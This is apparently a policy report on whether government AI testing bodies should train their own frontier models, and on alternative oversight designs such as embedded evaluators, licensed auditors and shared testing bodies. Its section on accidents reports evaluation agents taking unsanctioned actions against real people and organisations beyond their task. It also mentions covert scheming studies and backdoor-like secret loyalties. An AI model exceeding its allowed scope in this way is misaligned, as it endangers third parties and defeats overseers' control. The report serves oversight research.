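Idle chips are unlikely to turn a testing body into a frontier developer. In Britain, demand for time on public computers is so high that UK AISI is more likely to lose chips than to run out of uses for them. It would also have far too few idle chips. Suppose the institute had a tenth of Isambard-AI, as in the earlier example, and left it idle 70% of the time. Completing the frontier run in that idle time would take about a century. To finish it in five months, the government would need nearly 200 times as many chips, and buying that many would almost certainly be a deliberate decision.

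Adapting somebody else's model is a more realistic risk, because the computing time for some further training of a large open-weight model can cost as little as $1,000. An overseer might make such a model much better at hacking in order to measure the danger, and another part of the government might ask for the modified weights. If the overseer handed them over, it would have supplied a weapon without training a frontier model. No such case appears to be public.

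There is also little evidence that engineers push overseers into building frontier models. UK AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff in three years and hasn't trained one. Engineers who want to train frontier models can join a company much more easily than they can persuade a finance ministry to spend $700 million. But the institute has never had enough chips for a frontier run, so its example is weak evidence of what engineers would do if they had them.

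### The Foundation Model Taskforce

Ministers' interest in national models is much better documented. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, based on its Covid vaccine taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Its first aims included "sovereign" British capability in foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) and wider use of them in public services.

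In 2023, the £100 million would have more than covered the final training run for a model like GPT-4. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, that run costs about $28 million. Even at twice that price, it would have used less than half of the money, though salaries and preparatory experiments would have added a lot. But the government lacked people to do the work. When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, the science ministry had just one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute.

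The taskforce turned towards safety within months. In September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November the AI Safety Institute. Its new purpose was to help governments understand advanced AI well enough to make effective policy, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It might develop tools including secure methods of fine-tuning, which is level 4 work. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. The ministry remained responsible for finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities.

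A body with ambitions to build can therefore become one that only tests. But this was an unusually easy case, because the taskforce had hardly begun and nobody had a half-finished model to defend. The change also suited Sunak, who was about to host the first international summit on AI safety. The government didn't give up on sovereign AI, which the Sovereign AI Unit now pursues in the same ministry as UK AISI.

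### The Genesis Mission

The American government has gone further towards building. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

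The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a platform that uses federal scientific data "to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents". Each model would be built for a particular field, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Such a model might predict how a new alloy will behave, but it couldn't write software or hold a conversation, so training it would not make the department a frontier developer.

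Genesis has so far been mainly a customer for general-purpose AI. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a recorded demonstration that the department showed in July 2026, in which researchers choose among frontier models through a "Model Access Gateway" without buying access themselves. Microsoft is contributing $60 million, two thirds of it in cloud computing and AI credits, according to Burt's (2026) *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

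Burt also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis. That would pay for seven frontier runs, but the Department of Energy is dividing its research grants among many projects. Its first 278 awards totalled $250 million, an average of about $900,000. By October the programme had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

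The department's hardware plans are more ambitious. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a planned supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the speed assumed earlier for a European gigafactory, a machine of that size could complete the frontier run in a little over four months. The department would still need a team that could train such a model, and it would have to make thousands of scientists wait to use the machine. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has already had to dispute reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program.

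Genesis also has a military side. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) says that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, will focus on classified AI development. One of the programme's official challenges is to speed up the design of weapons systems. Outsiders can't tell whether the classified models will be specialised or general-purpose. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* reports Gil as saying that the department is preparing data to train "next generation" AI, a phrase that could describe either kind.

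Security agencies want AI that others can't use, but they don't always build it themselves. The NSA, for example, got Mythos from Anthropic. A contract or an early-access deal is quicker than training a model, and it gives an agency most of what it wants as long as the supplier cooperates.

### Testing in the Energy Department

Some American lawmakers have considered moving the testing centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Energy has secure laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and unlike Commerce, it doesn't have economic growth as its mission. According to Transformer, such a move is unlikely any time soon. The bill that a House committee approved in the summer calls only for a study of moving the centre elsewhere within Commerce.

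In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a separate testing programme in the Energy Department. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone who develops a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part. That threshold is a fifth of the frontier run, but more than twice what the big Llama model took. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A company that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, a year of minimum fines would be less than 1% of sales, so the ban on release would matter more.

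Developers would have to take part from the time they prepare to train a model. The department could therefore examine models that a company uses only internally, which the White House's review of new releases may miss.

Section 5(b)(8) of the bill would require the department's programme to propose forms of oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The bill defines this as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most kinds of thinking, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. It doesn't specify who would decide that such a system was likely.

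The clause would require the department to send Congress a plan within 360 days of the bill becoming law and to update it every year. Congress would decide what to do, and the clause would not let the department take over a company. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A much longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office has sections with the same titles, so the idea may return.

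The power to demand weights could matter more than the clause on nationalisation. A department that holds a frontier model's weights and has a supercomputer can run and modify the model without training its own. It would have most of what level 6 offers for almost none of the cost. The bill does not limit the use of the weights to testing. Federal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets, but running the model inside the department would not disclose any. The company could argue in court that using the model this way amounted to taking its property, though probably not until the department had already done so.

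The same department would also test private models while training its own under Genesis. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, until Congress abolished it in 1974 after years of complaints that the two jobs conflicted. Its regulatory work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of the rest eventually went to the Energy Department. Genesis is mostly building specialised models, so the conflict would be mild at first. It would become serious if the department trained a general-purpose model on Solstice and its own testers had to decide whether that model was safe.

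### When a government can both block and build

The main objection to a state-built frontier model is that it would concentrate too much power in the government. Governments can already get models shut down. In June 2026 an order from one American department led Anthropic to switch off two models for everybody within hours. A government with its own frontier model could shut down other people's models and keep using its own. Companies, journalists and opposition parties would then have nothing comparable to help them detect or resist what officials were doing with the government's model.

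Owning the weights would also mean the government didn't need a company's permission. Anthropic's talks with the Defense Department broke down over the phrase "any lawful use", which shows that a supplier can still object to how the state uses its model. Nobody outside the government could object in the same way if it used its own model. If that model refused certain orders, the government's engineers could retrain it to comply.

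Government employees can refuse orders too, but AI could make them less necessary. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who try to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those others. Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of n people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

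0.99ⁿ,

which is about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 people and 60% for 50 people. (The real figures would differ, because plotters choose people they trust and one refusal may encourage others.) An overseer might normally be among the bodies that notice such a plan. If it had built the model, it would share an employer, and perhaps a director, with the people misusing it.

This argument depends on AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, which today's models can't. Courts, elections and newspapers would still exist, and training a model doesn't give a laboratory control of an army. A government could also gain much of the same power by taking a company's weights or getting exclusive use of the company's best model, so a ban on state-built models would not be enough to prevent the danger.

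### If the state stays weak

Supporters of public capacity reply that a weak state leaves this power with a few companies. According to IFP, as a leading company automates more of its research, its internal models could become far more capable than those available to the public. This could give the company a great deal of economic power, or a big advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative, but points out that companies have often used such imbalances to cause widespread harm. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that company leaders might secretly train models to be loyal to them.

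A government that couldn't examine those models would have to rely on the company's account of what they did, which is a good reason to have levels 3 and 4. A secret loyalty would resemble a backdoor, and finding such a loyalty would take deeper access and people who had practised on models with planted backdoors.

Balancing a company's model with a state model is a weaker reason for level 6. The two might deter each other as rival armies do, but the sides would not be equal, because only the government can order the other side to switch off its model. A state model also wouldn't reveal what a company had hidden in its own. It would help most if a company defied the government and used its model against the state, but it would need to be roughly as strong as the company's model and ready in advance. A contract with a second company would be a much cheaper precaution, though it would fail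 if the companies acted together.

IFP wants more public capacity without this concentration of power. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the American testing centre, but warns against "establishing a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused". Whether a bigger centre would be misused depends largely on who controls it.

### Who controls the American testing centre

CAISSI is tiny and has never built a frontier model, but it lost much of its independence in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S.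 Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The centre's work also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June order that cut foreigners off, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

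Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger role in managing the centre. Around April the Commerce Secretary invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help run it, according to a report relayed by CNA. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

A larger budget would not have prevented any of this. The White House could have dismissed the centre's director just as easily if the budget had been $84 million instead of $10 million. More money might even have made the centre more attractive to control, since a large testing staff with deeper access to every company's models would be useful for other purposes.

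The White House has a case for the new arrangement. One official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Some people told the Associated Press that this could also bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. UK AISI benefits from similar closeness. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in Transformer's view the institute has more influence across government than the American centre does. But UK AISI still publishes many of its findings, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers decide, which they can't do with the American centre's unpublished results.

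The people now directing American testing are also responsible for promoting American AI. Kratsios announced the funding for Genesis, and if the programme produced a model that needed testing, the testers would answer to an official who had helped promote it. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and they report to the president and his chief of staff.

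Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. No one has shown that the White House changed a test result, but the reports are unpublished, so outsiders would probably not find out if it had.

### Accidents at a testing body

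An overseer can put the public at risk with a model it didn't build. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cyber test in which agents had open access to the internet and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. This was common practice, because testers wanted to see the most a model could do. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, AISI reports. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (The runs were not fully independent, since some agents used material that another had left online.)

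The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. But it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because the people the agents approached were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on the 28th, when general monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines involved. The institute also stopped related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. An overseer without good security engineers might have taken much longer to detect and contain the problem, so even a body that only tests models has a reason to employ technical staff.

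The institute then announced changes to its testing. Its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and they are adding finer controls over what an agent can reach. They are also introducing real-time monitors that can block actions outside a test's scope. They will design tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and will check that each task has a legitimate solution. In some of the July runs, faulty instructions had made it appear necessary for the agent to go beyond the intended task. By October the institute had made some security changes but still had work to do, according to the AI Security Institute.

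A state developer would face the same hazard on a much larger scale, because reinforcement learning involves a great many attempts by models whose behaviour nobody knows yet. Something a model does once in 100,000 runs would probably not appear in a test of 122 runs, but would occur about ten times in a million training runs.

Secrecy would make such accidents harder to learn from. UK AISI published an account of its mistakes in August and began arranging an outside review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If the same thing happened in a classified weapons programme, the people affected might never find out where the attack came from.

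## Ways to hold technical capacity without becoming a developer

A government that wants an expert regulator, but doesn't want the state to develop frontier models, can restrict how the regulator uses its skills or leave some of the work to outsiders. The table compares six designs. None of them guarantees access to closed models, which requires either a law granting it or the developer's consent.

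| Design | Capacity levels | Whom it depends on | What stops it from building for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body with legal limits on training and deployment | 1 to 5 | Developers, for closed models | The law and the size of its computing allowance |
| Separate bodies for testing, computing and building | 1 to 5 for the tester, up to 6 for the builder | The ministers who fund them | Nothing stops the builder, but the tester has no model to defend |
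| Evaluators inside companies | 1 to 3, including models in training | The company that lets them in | They work for no government and take no weights away |
| Licensed private auditors | 1 to 3 | The companies that pay them | They have no large computers and no state mission |
| Contracted non-profit research centre | 1 to 5 | The agency that funds it | The terms of its contract |
| Testing body shared by several countries | 1 to 5 | Its members and the developers' home governments | Members would have to agree on who controls the model |

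### Legal limits on training and deployment

A law could let an overseer train models for its own experiments but forbid it to release them or lend them to other departments, and limit its computing power. No AI overseer appears to work under such a law. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Each member country may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemical agents for research, medicine and protection (testing gas masks, for example), and international inspectors visit the main sites that make them.

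Legislators could set the overseer's computing limit in chip-hours. A thousand H100 chips running all year supply 8.76 million chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. Those chips would need 40 years to complete the frontier run but less than five months to repeat 1% of it. Unlike a limit on chips, a limit on hours would let the overseer rent 5,000 chips for a month. Legislators would have to revise the limit often. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computing when the limit was set.

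The limit would do almost nothing to stop the overseer from turning a large open-weight model into a hacking tool, because the further training might take only 500 chip-hours, or 0.006% of that allowance. The law would therefore also have to require staff to keep altered weights on the overseer's own machines and delete them after the experiment, with an exception for tools such as a model used to read test logs.

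Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill approved by a House committee in June 2026 would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the American testing centre may hire. Obernolte, the sponsor, proposed removing the cap, then withdrew the amendment because the right number wasn't yet clear. Capping the number of experts would make the tests worse without making misuse harder.

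### Separate bodies for testing and building

Belfield (2024) proposed four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would require developers to report frontier training runs in advance, and might eventually require them to get approval for both the run and the release. An international agency would monitor the national regimes. An international agreement would allow only countries with a certified regime to import the most advanced chips. A joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models.

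Belfield expects the joint project to be safer and less prone to misuse than one run by big technology companies or a single state. But under the plan, the joint project eventually absorbs the remaining projects. The American regulator would then oversee a single Western developer in which its own government is a partner, and would have no competitor to compare it with. The proposed international agency would also both promote AI research and police it, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did with nuclear power. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if frontier training no longer needed huge concentrations of chips.

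A country can separate the functions without adopting the rest. Britain has nearly done this, but one ministry funds UK AISI, the Bristol supercomputer and the Sovereign AI Unit. Moving UK AISI to a different ministry, or giving it a board that Parliament appoints, would probably protect it better than dividing the tasks further.

### Evaluators inside companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with "an independent external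 auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

An evaluator inside the company can see models months before a government tester does, but the company decides what the evaluator may look at and publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

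Under Anthropic's final terms, six employees of the outside evaluator METR now have desks and hardware at Anthropic and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to those. The team does not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

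OpenAI offered less. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers study the models' internals. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

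The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these limits, along with OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

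Employees may be wary of talking in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

An invited evaluator can still be critical. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Gyges objects that METR has too few people and close social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The objection about staffing has some support. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when METR and another non-profit investigated July's break-in by OpenAI's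 agents, three researchers had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank can't make them leave. A government could place examiners like these at AI developers, as the Institute for Progress recommends. At the institute's figure of $350,000 per person, teams of six at five developers would cost $10.5 million a year, roughly what Congress now gives the American testing centre. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power station, normally moves them after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Moving AI examiners from Anthropic to OpenAI would worsen the companies' fears about trade secrets, so the examiners might have to spend some months at headquarters in between.

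### Licensed private auditors

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have the American testing centre license private organisations to audit developers. The audit requirement would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The audits would take place twice a year, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. A developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, Transformer notes.

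Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, adopted the audits in July. Verifiers would compete, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice. Fathom argues that this would let methods improve faster than a law could prescribe them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an outside audit.

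Competition among auditors may reward leniency, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

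Copying this in AI would be difficult while so few auditors are qualified and some of them already do business with developers. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also runs a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such arrangements.

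Rechecking is easier to copy. If five developers were each audited twice a year and the government repeated three of the ten audits at random, an auditor that whitewashed one audit every year would have a 30% chance of being caught each year and an 83% chance over five years. To repeat an audit, the government needs its own testers and level 3 access, so licensing reduces its workload but not its need for expertise. It would also have to specify how thorough an audit must be. AVERI, an auditing institute led by a former OpenAI policy researcher, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that could help, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

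### Contracted research centres

In February 2025 the American testing centre chose the company Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be "costly and time-consuming". Four months later Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale AI.

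A regulator could get technical advice from a non-profit, which has no shares to sell. The American government already funds several dozen non-profit or university-run centres that each work mainly for one agency. They can see companies' confidential data but may not use it to compete with them. In 1960 the Air Force moved its missile advice to one of these centres, the new Aerospace Corporation, which made no hardware. The Air Force's previous adviser belonged to a company that also wanted to sell it hardware, and rival manufacturers objected to sharing their designs with it.

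An AI centre of this kind could pay more than the civil service, own chips and train small models. It would also reduce delays, because an agency can add tasks as they arise under a single agreement, typically for five years. If the agency needed a year to advertise and award each contract, the model it wanted to study would be out of date before work began.

The weakness is that the centre has one main customer. An agency that dislikes the findings can give it less work or let the agreement lapse. The agency can also ask the centre to build things, as the Air Force does with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which makes prototypes of radars and other military systems. The contract would have to bar the agency from asking for AI models, and the agency could later amend it.

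### A testing body shared by several countries

Testing the same model separately in ten countries wastes money. The EU avoids some of this duplication with medicines. The European Medicines Agency assigns a new drug to experts from two national regulators, and a committee with members from every EU country gives its opinion. The Commission's approval then applies throughout the EU. The international network of AI institutes is much looser, because each government keeps its own testers and decides what to share.

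A joint AI testing body could afford more specialists than most of its members could, and a developer would lose more business by refusing it. But the US government asked companies to withhold models even from Britain, and it might worry more about a body with staff from ten countries. One member's spy agency could obtain a finding meant for all members. Members might also still be arguing about embarrassing results when the developer released the model, so the director should be able to publish without a vote.

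Developers and members could at least keep some secrets from each other. MINT Research describes progress on confidential testing and quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who wrote that in one arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Rules that would help any of these designs

A duty to publish is the best tested of the supporting rules. American inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, must put most of their reports online within days of finishing them. An AI overseer couldn't publish a working jailbreak or a recipe for anthrax, but it could publish the result, outline the method and say whether it had withheld anything important. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked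 in the text.

Fixed terms protect directors only if someone other than the government of the day controls dismissal. The head of the GAO, Congress's auditor, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, and the law allows the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of these grounds. It is unclear whether a fixed term would have kept Collin Burns at the American testing centre for longer than four days.

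No country seems to have given legislators a log of how its AI overseer uses computing power. In Britain, an independent commissioner does something comparable for surveillance, inspecting how the police and intelligence agencies use their powers and reporting every year. A log of chip-hours would easily reveal a frontier training run. It would reveal a hacking tool only if it also recorded what staff trained and where every copy of the weights went, and legislators would need a technical auditor to read it for them.

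The rule against passing findings to offensive units resembles the American census law, which bars officials from giving people's answers to the police or other agencies. That law has worked for decades, but Congress suspended it during the Second World War, and the Census Bureau then helped the government locate Japanese Americans. A similar ban for AI would have to let testers warn developers and hospitals. The ban would be awkward in Britain because the NCSC, which needs the warnings, is part of GCHQ. The NCSC could still advise on tests if it received results only when the developer did and the institute logged each transfer.

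### A country with $20 million a year

For a mid-sized country with no frontier developer and $20 million a year to spend on oversight, building a model is the worst choice. The final training run for a model like Apertus would take $12 million to $18 million of that budget, and the frontier run would take 35 years of it. A full testing centre of its own would also be too expensive, since the Institute for Progress estimates that even a minimal American one would cost $26 million. Developers probably wouldn't commission a licensed audit for so small a market, so the country would do better to accept audits licensed elsewhere than to require its own. It can also read METR's reports for free.

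Sharing looks much more attractive. If the country and four similar ones each paid $12 million a year, their joint body would have $60 million, three quarters of UK AISI's budget. At the price given earlier, one thorough round of agent tests costs about $115,000 per model, so testing 30 models a year would cost $3.45 million. Five countries testing separately would spend over $17 million in total to get the same results, whereas sharing one set of tests would cost each country $690,000.

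The country could divide the other $8 million as follows:

- $4 million for 16 people at home, at $250,000 each including overheads, who would test models in the national language and advise hospitals and power companies;
- $2 million for a million rented chip-hours, mainly to study open-weight models;
- $2 million for university research, enough for four pretraining contracts like the one behind *Deep Ignorance*.

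If the American government cut off the joint body, the country would lose level 3 but keep the rest. The partners might also take years to agree on a treaty. If so, the country could begin by paying an established institute to take some of its staff on secondment.

This overseer could hardly become a frontier developer by accident, because a million chip-hours is less than 0.3% of the frontier run, so a legal limit on its computing would add little. But the country's own security service might well ask for an altered open-weight model, so the ban on sharing such models would be worth enacting before the first experiment.
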